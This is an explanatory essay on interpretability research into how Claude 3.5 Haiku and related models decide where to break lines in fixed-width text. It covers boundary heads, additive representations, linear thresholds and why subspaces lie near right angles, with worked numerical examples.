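Suppose the model stored the count i as i times one fixed vector and the width k as k times another. The score would then be a constant times i · k for any QK matrix. The product is 2,100 for a count of 42 and a width of 50, where 8 characters remain. It is also 2,100 for a count of 21 and a width of 100, where 79 remain. At the end of a line, the product is 2,500 for a width of 50 and 10,000 for a width of 100, so no fixed score marks that point. Gurnee and colleagues give this as one reason the counts need more than one dimension.

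The argument works only if the head can read nothing except the two numbers. If the states also contain a coordinate that is always one, the head can form the query (i, 1) and the key (1, −k). Their dot product is i − k, the negative of the number of characters remaining, so a fixed threshold on it works at every width.

This score would rise steadily towards the end of the line, so it could not peak at a chosen distance. It would also have the same resolution problem as a straight code. Resolution therefore seems the better reason for the curve. Once the counts are on a curve, comparing them by rotation takes little computation.

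### Why one head is not enough

A head with an offset of 11 has the same score, 0.81, at 5 and at 17 characters remaining, because both are six characters from its peak. But "aluminum" would not fit in 5 characters and would fit easily in 17. The paper also uses 5 and 17 as its example for one of the real heads, head 0, which on its own would produce similar outputs in the two cases. The head with an offset of 3 separates them clearly, with a score of 0.98 at 5 characters remaining and 0.10 at 17.

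A single head is also imprecise near its peak, where the cosine is almost flat. When the characters remaining fall from 11 to 10, the score of the head with an offset of 11 changes by only 0.005. The score of the other head changes by 0.074, over 13 times as much. Combining heads with different offsets can therefore improve precision, because one head's score changes more where another's is nearly flat.

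In the circle example, two heads are enough for perfectly even spacing if their offsets are a quarter of a period apart (15 characters when T is 60) and they write their scores in perpendicular directions. If the first score is cos θ, the second is sin θ. Together they give a point on a circle that moves by the same amount for every character.

The real heads are less tidy. A boundary head's output to the residual stream is roughly its attention weight on the newline times a vector it copies from there. As the end of the line approaches, this output mostly grows and shrinks along one direction. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters remaining, from 0 to 39, and projected the outputs of three heads in one layer onto the space of these probes.

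| Head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0 to 10 and 15 to 20 |
| Head 1 | 10 to 20 |
| Head 2 | 5 to 15 |

Head 0's response changes little between 10 and 15 characters remaining, as expected if it peaks there. The responses of heads 1 and 2 change a lot in that range. In the aluminum prompt, where 8 characters remain, heads 0 and 2 provide most of the resolution.

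Each output is almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the three follows a two-dimensional curve with evenly spaced points. Two principal components capture 92% of the variance in the representation of characters remaining, while the character count needed six dimensions to reach 95%. The model can use fewer dimensions here because it has a much smaller range of values to tell apart.

After finding one boundary head, the researchers predicted that there had to be others, because a single head's output would not have enough curvature. They then found more at several layers, usually in sets of about three with similar relative offsets. This correct prediction is better evidence for the geometric account than a description fitted afterwards would be.

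The paper also shows a head with no offset, which aligns equal counts and widths, and one with the opposite offset, which matches each count with a smaller width. The second head's score would peak only after the line had passed its limit, which does not happen in correctly wrapped text. The head could still be useful, because its score would keep rising up to the end of the line.

The Llama model that Dunefsky and colleagues studied has a similar group of three heads, which respond over overlapping distances from a target length. In that model, every eight heads share one set of keys, and these three heads all use the same set, so any difference in what they match must come from their queries. On the circle, the width stays in place and each head rotates the count by its own angle.

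In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the boundary heads activate a family of features about a third of the way through the model. Each feature is active at certain distances from the end of the line, whatever the next word is. The paper compares these features to boundary cells, neurons that fire when an animal is a certain distance from a wall.

### False matches and the softmax

A score made from a single wave repeats, so with a period of 60 characters, a head responds to 68 characters remaining exactly as it does to 8. The model's curves combine waves of several lengths that don't all repeat at the same distance, so the score peaks highest at the true match. The ringing described for the character count still produces smaller peaks elsewhere.

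In the five-dimensional example with 150 counts, such a peak reached a similarity of 0.20 at a distance of 75, compared with 1 at a distance of zero. If a head shifts the similarity pattern by 11 characters, the true match is at 11 characters remaining and a false one appears at 86, near the start of a long line.

Gurnee and colleagues credit the softmax with making the model robust to these false matches. The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between attention weights. Suppose the head's score s is ten times the similarity, and all the other tokens together compete as strongly as one token with a score of 6. The attention on the newline is then

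e^s / (e^s + e^6)

At the true match, s is 10 and the newline gets 98% of the attention. At the false match, s is 2 and it gets 2%. A 5 to 1 ratio in similarity becomes about 55 to 1 in attention. The factor of ten and the competing score are invented for illustration, but attention amplifies differences in similarity this way whenever the scores are spread widely enough.

This works only because other tokens compete with the newlines for attention. Attention weights sum to one, so if the head could attend only to newlines, their total weight would be one at every distance and could not indicate how much room is left.

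### How do several earlier lines combine?

So far we have treated the line width as a single number that the model can look up. In the aluminum prompt the limit is 50, but the two complete lines have 49 and 47 characters. Measured against those lines, the room left is 7 or 5 characters instead of 8. The difference doesn't matter for "aluminum", which needs 9 characters with its space, or for "tin", which needs 4. But if the atomic number were 29, the next word would be "copper", which needs 7, and a model that used only the last complete line to estimate the width would break too early.

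Gurnee and colleagues leave open how the model combines the lengths of earlier lines, but suggest that it might take the maximum over the document or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. In correctly wrapped text the maximum is the better estimate, because no line exceeds the limit, so the longest is closest to it. Here the maximum would be 49, which leaves room for "copper". An average that gives each line half the weight of the next would be about 47.7, and "copper" would not fit. But one overlong line, such as a web address, would distort the maximum for the rest of the document, while an average would recover after a few lines.

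The model may not need a single estimate. A boundary head can score each earlier newline separately and output a weighted average of what it copies from them. In that case, the model would combine the lines during the comparison itself. The evidence on boundary heads is compatible with this but does not show that it happens.

There is some evidence that the model relates lines to one another. The activity of another family of features at newlines depends on how many characters were still free when the line ended. This helps predict the next word, because a word short enough to fit would have stayed on the previous line. After a 47-character line, the model can only work out how much space was free if it has an estimate of the limit from somewhere other than that line's length.

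Behaviour in an open model is harder to interpret. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on text wrapped at widths of up to 300 characters. Its line breaks missed the correct place by 13.5 characters on average, with larger errors at larger widths. When it had seen only one to three earlier lines, the average error was 32.9 characters. Seeing more lines helps, as we would expect if the model were pooling their lengths.

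However, when Todd and colleagues trained a small set of additional weights on newline prediction, the error with one to three lines fell to 6.8 characters. So even a few lines contain enough information for a much better estimate than the original model makes. The original model's large errors may come partly from failing to treat the text as wrapped, which extra lines would also help with.

Gurnee and colleagues also did not study how the model handles uncertainty in its counts, or how it adapts when the line width changes partway through a document. Prompts with deliberately uneven lines could test part of this. If an early line is long and the recent ones are short, a model that estimates the width from the longest line should break lines later than one that uses a moving average of line lengths.

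## How do the room left and the next word's length become one linear threshold?

After the boundary heads run, the state at "called" contains an estimate of the characters remaining. Later layers add a prediction of the next word. To choose between this word and a newline, the model has to compare i, the number of characters remaining, with j, the length of the next token including its space. In the running example, i is 8, and j is 4 for "tin" and 9 for "aluminum".

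Gurnee and colleagues looked for these two numbers at about 90% of the model's depth. For each value of i, they averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that much room left. For each value of j, they averaged it over all tokens followed by a token of that length, ignoring any newline in between. They then computed the principal components of both sets of averages together, for values from 1 to 15. Each set traces a curve that bends only moderately, and the two curves lie in subspaces almost at right angles to each other.

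Next, the researchers added each average for i to each average for j, which gives 225 sums, one for every combination of room and length. In the first three principal components of these sums, a plane separates the combinations in which the word fits from those that need a line break. The same plane defines a hyperplane in the full residual stream, since all the other directions can be given zero weight.

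If i is the room left and j is the next word's length, the line should break when j is greater than i. The paper writes the decision to break as i − j ≥ 0, but with these meanings that inequality holds when the word fits. The difference i − j is 4 for "tin" and −1 for "aluminum". Below, a positive score means that the word fits and a negative score means a break.

For Llama-3.1-8B, Todd and colleagues instead count a newline as valid if the character count plus the length of the next word is at least the line width. This agrees with j > i if the word's length excludes the space. With a character count of 42 and a line width of 50, a newline is valid before "aluminum" (42 + 8 = 50) but not before "tin" (42 + 3 = 45).

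### How good is the plane on real text?

The 225 sums are constructed points, and the states of real tokens scatter around them. When Gurnee and colleagues applied the plane to real data, it predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.91. This means that if you pick at random one position where a newline should come next and one where it should not, the first has about a 91% chance of scoring further towards the "break" side than the second. Guessing would give 50%.

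An AUC of 0.91 can correspond to an accuracy below 91%. If the scores in the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, this AUC would put their centres 1.9 standard deviations apart, and the best threshold would still misclassify about 17% of each group. AUC also depends on which positions are sampled. Early in a line there is plenty of room for any word, so a sample with many such positions gives a higher AUC than a sample of close calls. Adding a constant to every score leaves AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank. The 0.91 is therefore evidence that the direction is right, but it doesn't test whether the threshold is in the right place.

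Gurnee and colleagues attribute the errors to the three-dimensional classifier and to Claude 3.5 Haiku's own mistakes about the next token. Those mistakes also affect the averages, because the labels use the true next token in place of the model's prediction. If the prediction had the right length 80% of the time and an unrelated length otherwise, the curve for j would keep its shape but shrink to 80% of its size. A plane fitted to the shrunken curve would then give length 25% too much weight whenever the model's prediction was right.

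It is also less impressive than it looks that a plane can separate the 225 sums. Imagine that at this depth the state contained nothing except the finished decision, a vector d for a break and zero otherwise. If all 225 combinations were equally common, the average for room i would be d · (15 − i)/15, because 15 − i of the 15 lengths do not fit. The average for length j would be d · (j − 1)/15. Their sum is

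d · (14 + j − i)/15

which is at least d when the word doesn't fit and at most 14/15 of d when it does. A threshold between these values would separate all the sums perfectly, even though the state contained neither number.

But then both sets of averages would lie along direction d. The two measured sets are nearly at right angles to each other, so a shared decision vector can't be the full explanation. The state must contain separate information about room and length.

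### Why adding two vectors is enough

Leaving out the overall average, which only contributes a constant, we can write the state for a given combination as u(i) + v(j). Here u(i) is a vector set by the room and v(j) a vector set by the length. A state of this form is an additive representation. For any readout direction w, the score is

w · (u(i) + v(j)) = w · u(i) + w · v(j) = f(i) + g(j)

Whatever the shape of the two curves, the readout turns the room left, i, into one number, f(i), and the next word's length, j, into another, g(j), and adds them. The score should go up with more room and down with a longer word, so f should rise and g should fall. We can think of r(j) = −g(j) as the room that a word of length j requires, measured on the readout's scale. The word fits when f(i) is greater than r(j).

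This rule is correct for every combination exactly when the steps of the two functions interleave:

r(1) < f(1) < r(2) < f(2) < r(3) < f(3) < …

The chain is necessary because two inequalities must hold for any amount of room i. A word of exactly i characters fits, so r(i) must be less than f(i). A word with one more character does not fit, so f(i) must be less than r(i + 1). Combining these inequalities for all i gives the chain. The chain is also sufficient, because the values for words of i or fewer characters are to the left of f(i), so those words fit, and the values for longer words are to the right, so those words do not.

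For values from 1 to 15, the rule is therefore correct for all 225 combinations if it is correct for 29 of them, the 15 exact fits and the 14 cases where the word is one character too long.

The chain fixes the order of the values of f and r but not the gaps between them, so neither function has to be linear. The simplest choice is f(i) = i + ½ and r(j) = j. The ½ puts the boundary midway between an exact fit and a word one character too long. With 8 characters remaining, and counting the space before each word, "tin" scores 8.5 − 4 = 4.5 and fits, while "aluminum" scores 8.5 − 9 = −0.5 and causes a line break.

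Taking the square root of both scales gives f(i) = √(i + ½) and r(j) = √j. Both scales now flatten as the numbers grow, but the rule still gives the right answer for every combination, because taking square roots never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. The margin is smaller for long words, however. A word that is one character too long misses the threshold by 0.19 when 1 character remains, by 0.08 when 8 remain, and by 0.06 when 15 remain. The same noise in the estimates would therefore cause more mistakes where the scale is flatter.

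### What happens when the scales do not match?

The comparison can fail if only one of the two scales is nonlinear. Suppose the readout scores i characters of room as 2√i but a word of j characters as j. With 9 characters free, the room scores 2 · 3 = 6, so the rule rejects a 7-character word that would fit.

This fault shows up in the variant with "copper" but not in the two running examples. The room is 8 characters in all three cases, and the scores are as follows.

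| Scales for room and length | Tin (j = 4) | Copper (j = 7) | Aluminum (j = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + ½ and j | 4.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 |
| √(i + ½) and √j | 0.92 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| 2√i and j | 1.66 | −1.34 | −3.34 |

The mismatched rule would break the line before "copper" unnecessarily. No choice of weight a and constant b in f(i) = a√i + b can fix the rule over the whole range from 1 to 15. With 1 character free, the rule must accept a word of length 1 and reject a word of length 2, so a + b must lie between 1 and 2. With 15 characters free, it must accept a word of length 15, so 3.87a + b must be greater than 15. Together, these conditions require a > 4.5. But then f(4) = 2a + b is greater than 5.5, so the rule accepts a word of five characters when only four are free.

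The readout can only use the functions of i that the state provides. A curve in two or more dimensions gives it some choice, because different directions produce different functions f. It also matters how strongly the curve bends. Let the 15 values of i lie on a circular arc, 6 degrees apart, and let the lengths lie on a straight line. One readout of the arc is

f(i) = 8.5 + 10 · sin(6° · (i − 8))

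which is never more than 0.31 away from i + ½. This is less than the half step that the chain allows, so all 225 combinations come out right, although the arc spans 84 degrees.

With steps of 12 degrees, the arc would flatten so much towards its ends that no readout of it could match a straight scale for length. If the lengths lay on a similar arc, the distortions would match and an exact rule would again be possible. The moderate curvature that Gurnee and colleagues found is therefore compatible with a linear decision, even if neither quantity has a perfectly straight scale.

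### What can a sum not express?

An additive representation has a strict limit. It works for "is j greater than i?", but no linear threshold on it can answer "is i equal to j?", even if each number can only be 1 or 2. Write s(i, j) = f(i) + g(j) for the score. Then

s(1,1) + s(2,2) = f(1) + f(2) + g(1) + g(2) = s(1,2) + s(2,1)

A test for equality would need s(1,1) and s(2,2) to be above some threshold t, and s(1,2) and s(2,1) to be at most t. Then s(1,1) + s(2,2) would exceed 2t and s(1,2) + s(2,1) would not, which is impossible because the two sums are equal. Geometrically, the four states are the corners of a parallelogram, and no hyperplane can separate its diagonals because they share a midpoint.

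Comparing sizes avoids this problem because every word that fits in 8 characters also fits in 9, so more room only adds acceptable words. If the room grew from 8 to 9, a test for equality would have to stop accepting words of length 8 and start accepting words of length 9.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, place this limit in a general theory. They consider inputs made of several components, with a separate coordinate for each possible value of each component. A linear readout of such an input can only assign a number to each component and add the numbers. It can learn to add magnitudes, but it can't learn equivalence relations, of which equality is the simplest. A sum can solve ordering, even though that task looks very similar to testing equality.

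A model can overcome the limit with a nonlinear step before the readout. One unit could compute max(0, i − j) and another max(0, j − i). Their sum is the absolute difference between i and j, which is zero only if they are equal, so a threshold at ½ separates equal pairs from unequal ones.

However, not every nonlinear step works. Lippl and Stachenfeld also analyse a very wide layer with random weights, followed by a trained readout. This model can memorise which training pairs are equal by assigning each pair an additional value. A new pair has no such value, so the model can only add one value per component. The theory covers models with a fixed representation, where only the readout is trained. A transformer also trains its inner layers, so it could learn a nonlinear step that suits the task.

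Attention can also compute things that a sum of separate contributions can't, because an attention score multiplies the state at one token by the state at another. This lets a boundary head peak at one particular distance from the end of the line, which amounts to testing whether the count plus an offset equals the width. The final decision needs only a sum, because it just tests which of two numbers is larger.

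Additive models also can't handle exceptions well. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) analyses models that learn which of two items ranks higher. A fully additive model gives each item a number and ranks the item with the larger number higher. It generalises to new pairs, but it can't memorise pairs that contradict the overall order. In linebreaking, a fully additive rule could not learn an exception such as breaking before a 5-character word when 7 characters are free and still treat all the other combinations correctly.

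A sum can handle exceptions that apply to a whole context, though. If the state contains a third vector for text that is not wrapped, this vector adds a constant to the score and can prevent a line break whatever the next word is. Links in Markdown and footnotes in LaTeX might work similarly, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study these cases.

### Features on either side of the boundary

The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt shows the same decision in terms of features. The most influential feature in the graph appears late in the model and is active when the next word would make the line too long. Gurnee and colleagues call this kind of feature a break predictor. On this prompt, its two strongest inputs are a feature for the planned word "aluminum" and one of the features that the boundary heads activate near the end of a line. The break predictor raises the probability of a newline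 and lowers that of "aluminum".

The model also has break suppressors, which lower the probability of a newline when the next token would only just fit. They are useful because the boundary features respond to the end of the line regardless of the next word. Without the suppressors, the model might break a line with 8 characters remaining just as readily before "copper" as before "aluminum".

| Feature | When it is active | Effect on the newline |
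|---|---|---|
| Boundary feature | Close to the end of the line, for a next token of any length | Indirect, through later features |
| Break predictor | The most likely next token is longer than the room left | Raises its probability |
| Break suppressor | The next token just fits | Lowers its probability |

Like the count features, a break predictor is active only when a weighted sum of the state's coordinates, with weights given by the feature's encoder vector, exceeds a threshold. On an additive state, this sum is again f(i) + g(j) for some f and g. The boundary where the feature turns on can therefore be a hyperplane of the kind derived above, with the feature active on the "break" side. An active break predictor adds a vector to the stream that raises the newline's logit.

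A nonlinear unit can be useful even when a hyperplane already separates the cases, because a purely linear readout changes the newline's logit in proportion to the distance from the plane. With the scales i + ½ and j, "aluminum" is 0.5 beyond the threshold, while a word that is ten characters too long is 9.5 beyond it. A linear readout would raise the newline's logit 19 times as much in the second case, although both cases need a break. A nonlinear unit can make the response more even. It can also stay at zero when the word fits, so the comparison doesn't affect ordinary predictions in the middle of a line.

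The features and the hyperplane both describe the decision, but they may not match exactly. Gurnee and colleagues introduce the geometry to explain how a model could build a break predictor from the boundary and next-word features. Comparing the break predictor's encoder vector with the direction perpendicular to the plane would check the match directly. The nonlinear function in a feature also belongs to the dictionary that the researchers trained. The model's own nonlinear step happens in its MLP neurons, and a single feature may summarise many of them. The researchers' interventions change the character count and the characters remaining, so they don't test the final hyperplane directly.

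Break suppressors are harder to explain with a single threshold. A 5-character word just fits in 5 characters of space, and a 10-character word just fits in 10. A 10-character word does not fit in 5, and a 5-character word has plenty of room in 10. A suppressor for all narrow fits would have to be active in the first two cases and inactive in the last two. A threshold on an additive state can't do this, for the same reason it can't test for equality.

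Gurnee and colleagues found larger families of both kinds of feature, which may resolve the problem because each suppressor could cover a small range. On a curved representation, f can peak at one amount of room and g at one length. If their sum exceeds the threshold only when both are near their peaks, the feature is active for a small patch of combinations, and several such features can together cover the border. The paper also describes suppressors more broadly, as active when the predicted token is shorter than the room left, a condition that a single threshold can implement.

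Some break predictors are active even where the model should not produce a newline. Claude 3.5 Haiku's tokenizer can mark a capital letter with a separate zero-width token, which has to come directly before its word. Break predictors are sometimes active on this token when the next word, such as "Aluminum", is too long for the line, even though a newline there would separate the mark from the word. Their activity therefore depends on the comparison between the room left and the word's length, and other parts of the model must prevent the break.

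### Words and tokens that the rule leaves out

The plane uses the length of the next token, but the decision depends on the length of the next word. If a tokenizer split "aluminum" into "alum" and "inum", the first piece would need only 5 characters with its space and would fit in the 8 that remain. The model would then start a word it could not finish on the line. To avoid this, it needs the length of the whole word before it produces the first piece. Gurnee and colleagues say there must be some additional complexity for outputs of several tokens, which they could not see.

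Punctuation causes a smaller version of the same problem. When the atomic number is 20, the next word is "calcium", which needs exactly 8 characters including its space, so it fits by the rule for single tokens. But if a full stop follows, the two together need 9 characters, and the line should break before the word.

The rule also assumes a single candidate for the next word. Suppose 8 characters remain, and the model gives "tin" a probability of 0.4 and "aluminum", "chromium" and "magnesium" 0.2 each. Counting the space before each word, the most likely word fits, and so does the probability-weighted average length of 7.2 characters, but there is a 60% chance that the next word is too long. A model that handled this correctly would move the probability of every overlong word to the newline, which would get 0.6, and leave "tin" at 0.4.

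Claude 3.5 Haiku does not seem to only move probability from overlong words to the newline. Gurnee and colleagues compared its predictions at the end of a line with its predictions on an identical prompt without newlines. If it did only this, the words that fit would have the same probabilities in both cases, but the two distributions were quite different. Removing the newlines also changes what kind of text the model appears to be reading, which could itself alter the predictions, so the comparison doesn't rule out a partial shift.

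Some features do adjust roughly for other candidates. The paper shows one feature that predicts a line break and another that suppresses it. They have opposite effects on the newline, but both lower the logits of longer tokens. Gurnee and colleagues explain that if the model is wrong about the next token, the correct one must still be short enough to fit. This adjustment makes long words in general less likely near the end of a line, but it is much cruder than comparing each candidate's length with the room left.

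## Why would the two quantities lie at right angles?

In the late layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the room left on the line and the next word's length vary in almost perpendicular subspaces. A hyperplane needs only an additive state with matching scales to separate words that fit from words that don't, and two vectors can be added at any angle. The right angle therefore needs a separate explanation, although Gurnee and colleagues argue that it is why a hyperplane separates the cases.

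### What a linear decision requires

The scales f(i) for room and g(j) for length both come from the same readout direction w, so choosing one could restrict the other. They don't restrict each other if the two subspaces are linearly independent, meaning they share no direction. For any scale available in the first subspace and any available in the second, some w then produces both. The subspaces don't need to be at right angles for this, since two lines at 30 degrees are also linearly independent.

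Even linear independence isn't necessary. If the model stored room and length along one line in opposite directions, the state would contain only their difference, and a threshold near zero would still give the right answer. If it stored them in the same direction, the state would contain only their sum, which doesn't determine whether the word fits. Room for 8 characters and a 4-character word add up to 12, as do room for 3 characters and a 9-character word, but only the first word fits.

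### What the angle does to noise

The angle matters more when the estimates are noisy. The following calculation is a simplified model, not a result from Gurnee and colleagues. Let the room x and the length y lie along two unit vectors a and b with cosine c:

state = x · a + y · b + noise

The noise has the same variance σ² in every direction. A readout w picks up noise with variance σ²|w|², so shorter readouts are more precise.

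To read x alone, w must satisfy w · a = 1 and w · b = 0. The shortest such vector is (a − cb)/(1 − c²), and its squared length is 1/(1 − c²). To read the difference x − y, w must satisfy w · a = 1 and w · b = −1. The shortest solution is (a − b)/(1 − c), with a squared length of 2/(1 − c).

| Cosine c between the axes | 0.9 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle | 26° | 90° | 120° | 154° |
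| Squared length for one quantity alone | 5.26 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 5.26 |
| Squared length for the difference | 20.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| Chance of wrongly accepting "aluminum" | 35% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The last row assumes bell-shaped noise with a σ of 0.3 characters. It also assumes a threshold halfway between an exact fit and a word one character too long, so "aluminum" misses by half a character.

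Right angles are best for a model that must read each quantity separately. At a cosine of −0.9, the variance in reading either quantity alone is over five times what it is at a right angle. Opposed axes would be best if the model used only the difference between the quantities, and at the extreme they would halve the variance in reading that difference compared with right angles.

A model that reads the room and the length separately, as well as their difference, needs a compromise. If all three matter equally, their total variance is lowest at c = √3 − 2, or about −0.27, which is an angle of 106 degrees. At 90 degrees, the total is within 7% of this minimum. Small deviations from 90 degrees also add little variance, since at 80 degrees the variance of the difference is only 21% higher. Noise alone is therefore a reason to avoid small angles, but hardly a reason for the angle to be exactly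 90 degrees.

Right angles also make the readout simpler, because a · state then equals x (plus noise). At any other angle, it equals x + cy (plus noise), where c is the cosine of the angle, and a later layer must correct for the cy term. With a cosine of 0.25, a room of 8 characters before a 9-character word would read as 10.25.

Claude 3.5 Haiku probably needs to keep the two quantities separate. Late in the model, the directions that indicate the length of the next word must partly reflect which word the model is about to output. If the room axis had a positive component along them, extra room would raise the logits of long words even in the middle of a line, where the room left shouldn't affect the choice of word. Near the end of a line, a little of this interference might help, because the model has features that lower the logits of long tokens there.

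All of this assumes that the noise is equal in every direction. If most of it lay along one direction, good readouts would put little weight on that direction, and the best angle would change.

### Separate beliefs about separate processes

The structure of the training data could also favour right angles. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) considers the hidden process that generates a sequence of tokens. To predict well, a model needs an estimate of that process's state, which in simple cases is a probability for each possible hidden state. If the process has several parts, or factors, the model could keep one joint estimate covering all their combinations or a separate estimate for each factor.

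Take two factors with two states each. Let p be the probability that the first factor is in its first state, and q the same for the second factor. If the beliefs are independent, the four combinations have the probabilities

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q)

A joint belief over four combinations needs three dimensions, since the probabilities must sum to one. But p and q determine all four probabilities, and p and q are each a linear function of those probabilities (p, for example, is the sum of the first two). Separate beliefs can therefore be stored in two dimensions without losing information. The difference grows quickly with the number of factors. For five factors with three states each, a joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs need 5 · 2 = 10.

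This works if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that each new token updates the belief about each factor separately. The factors may still influence one another through the tokens they produce.

Shai and colleagues prove that a linear map can convert the joint beliefs into separate ones in orthogonal subspaces without losing information. The theorem does not imply that a model must use this arrangement, since storing p and q along axes at 60 degrees would also take two dimensions and lose nothing. The researchers ran experiments to test the further hypothesis that transformers tend to use orthogonal subspaces.

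Researchers trained small transformers, with four layers and 120 dimensions, on sequences produced by five hidden processes running in parallel. Three were Mess3 processes, which each produced one of three symbols at every step, and two were Bloch Walk processes, which each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols formed a single token, which gave 3³ · 4² = 432 tokens, plus one to mark the start. The transformers received each token only as an arbitrary integer, so they had to learn from the statistics that it had five parts.

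After training, a linear regression on the states recovered the beliefs about all five processes. The number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance had fallen from about 100 to 11. The predicted number was 10 for separate beliefs and 135 for a joint one. A network with 120 dimensions cannot hold the full joint belief, so this result could simply reflect a lack of space. The researchers therefore also trained networks with 480 dimensions, which is enough for the joint belief, and these also tended toward separate beliefs.

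### How Shai and colleagues measured the angles

The researchers found the subspace for each process using what they call a vary-one analysis. They changed the symbols of one process while keeping the sequences of the other four fixed, and subtracted the average state for each fixed setting. They then pooled the results over many settings and took the leading principal components.

One test compares the sum of the subspaces' dimensions with the dimension of their union. At the 95% variance level, the five subspaces had 14 dimensions in total and their union had 12, which the researchers interpret as approximate orthogonality. But even an exact match would only establish linear independence, and the 95% threshold makes the test only slightly stricter. Two equally strong lines with cosine c split their variance into shares of (1 + c)/2 and (1 − c)/2, so they count as two dimensions whenever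 c is below 0.9, which is true at 30 degrees as well as at 90.

Their overlap measure is more informative. It uses the principal angles between two subspaces, which start with the smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other and continue with the remaining perpendicular directions. If k is the dimension of the smaller subspace and σ₁ to σₖ are the cosines of these angles, then

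overlap = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²)/k

The overlap is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if the larger subspace contains the smaller. For two lines, it is c². During training, the overlap fell markedly for all ten pairs of processes, but only between the first two principal components of each. The theory likewise assigns two dimensions to each process.

The separation began in the token embeddings, before any attention. The trained embedding matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, which matches the number of dimensions the five sets of symbols need. Three of the sets have three symbols and need two dimensions each, and the other two have four symbols and need three each, for a total of 3 · 2 + 2 · 3 = 12.

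In a second experiment, each process depended on the symbols of those before it, so Shai and colleagues could not vary one while leaving the rest unchanged. For such cases they propose fitting a single regression from the state to all five beliefs and taking the subspace spanned by each belief's weights. They note that a good fit doesn't by itself imply right angles, because a regression can also recover beliefs accurately from overlapping subspaces. The networks again used about 10 dimensions, so the tendency to represent beliefs separately does not require fully independent processes.

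### When separate beliefs cost accuracy

The researchers also replaced tokens with random ones, with a probability of up to 0.5, which made separate beliefs about the five processes inadequate. A token that is very unlikely for one process is then probably noise, so it should count for less as evidence about the other four. The five beliefs therefore depend on each other, and storing them separately loses that dependence.

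At every noise level, the networks still compressed their states to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. At noise levels up to 0.05, the states stayed close to that arrangement. At 0.1 and above, they gradually spread into more dimensions, and the networks recovered predictive information that the separate beliefs had left out. So for part of training, the compact representation made the networks' predictions worse than they could have been.

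Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have an inductive bias towards separate beliefs. But the first ten dimensions probably provide most of the improvement in prediction, so gradient descent may find them first even without a preference for factors. Recurrent networks, an older architecture without attention, showed a weaker version of the effect. One with 64 dimensions settled at about 16 dimensions instead of 10.

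Fixed-width text only partly meets the condition of conditional independence. Writers of ordinary prose choose words without regard to the margin, so in the middle of a line the next word and the line width are roughly independent. A newline links them because it means the next word did not fit. For example, the first line of the aluminum prompt has 49 characters. If the limit is 50, any next word would have been too long, but if the limit is 52, the next word must have at least three letters. The estimates of the next word and the line width stay linked until that word appears.

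The model chooses between "aluminum" and a newline before that link arises, so the theory gives some reason to expect separate subspaces at that point. Applying the theory to Claude 3.5 Haiku is still a large extrapolation from small networks trained on synthetic sequences.

### Right angles that develop during training

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) tracks how the overlap between two subspaces changes during training. Small, 128-dimensional transformers learned to continue three kinds of sequence: rolls of a biased die, Markov chains (in which each symbol depends on the one before), and examples of a linear regression. Each sequence had a hidden task, such as one particular die. Three major tasks accounted for 90% of the training sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks shared the rest.

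The task vector of a major task is the average state for that task minus the average over all tasks. The three task vectors sum to zero, so they span at most a plane. On sequences from familiar tasks, the state was close to a weighted average of task vectors, with weights that roughly matched the probabilities given by Bayes' rule.

On a die it has never seen, the model predicts better if it relies on the frequencies in the sequence itself. Yan and colleagues measured how much of the average state for such new tasks lay in the plane of the major tasks. The share started high in every network, then stayed high when there were few minor tasks and fell close to zero when there were many. The networks therefore learn the near-orthogonality, and whether they do depends on the training data.

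A theorem in the paper partly explains this. A six-sided die has five free probabilities, too many to represent accurately in a plane if similar states must lead to similar predictions. The states for new dice must therefore leave the plane, but they could do so at any angle. Yan and colleagues suggest that right angles minimise interference when dimensions are scarce, which is the same reason we get from the noise calculation. They call this explanation hypothetical and list the lack of a theory among the paper's limitations.

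The researchers then suppressed each subspace in turn and measured what percentage of the benefit from context the model lost.

| Sequences | Task plane suppressed: major tasks | Task plane suppressed: new tasks | Second subspace suppressed: major tasks | Second subspace suppressed: new tasks | Random directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211.1% | 12.1% | 4.0% | 95.8% | 2.9% |
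| Markov chains | 132.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% | 99.6% | 3.0% |
| Linear regression | 83.6% | −1.0% | 3.0% | 85.4% | 1.9% |

The networks clearly relied on different directions for familiar and new tasks. However, the researchers searched for the second subspace only among directions perpendicular to the task plane, so their method guaranteed the right angle in this experiment. The evidence that right angles develop is the falling overlap.

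Results from the same networks show that whether a state is additive is a separate question from whether its parts lie at right angles. Yan and colleagues tested whether the state was the sum of a vector for the task and a vector for the current token. For dice, interactions between task and token accounted for at most 1.3% of the variance between the averages. For Markov chains, the interactions' share rose from under 0.1% in the first layer to 51% in the last. This makes sense because the next symbol of a chain depends on the current symbol in a different way for each task. The 225 points for linebreaking are additive by construction. Averaging the real states for each combination of room and length would test whether the model's own representation is additive.

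### How nearly perpendicular are random directions?

In a high-dimensional space, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. If one unit vector lies along the first coordinate axis and another is chosen at random, the cosine between them is the random vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to one, so each square is 1/d on average, and the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size.

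| Dimensions d | 6 | 120 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical size of the cosine | 0.41 | 0.091 | 0.016 |
| Typical deviation from 90° | 24° | 5.2° | 0.9° |

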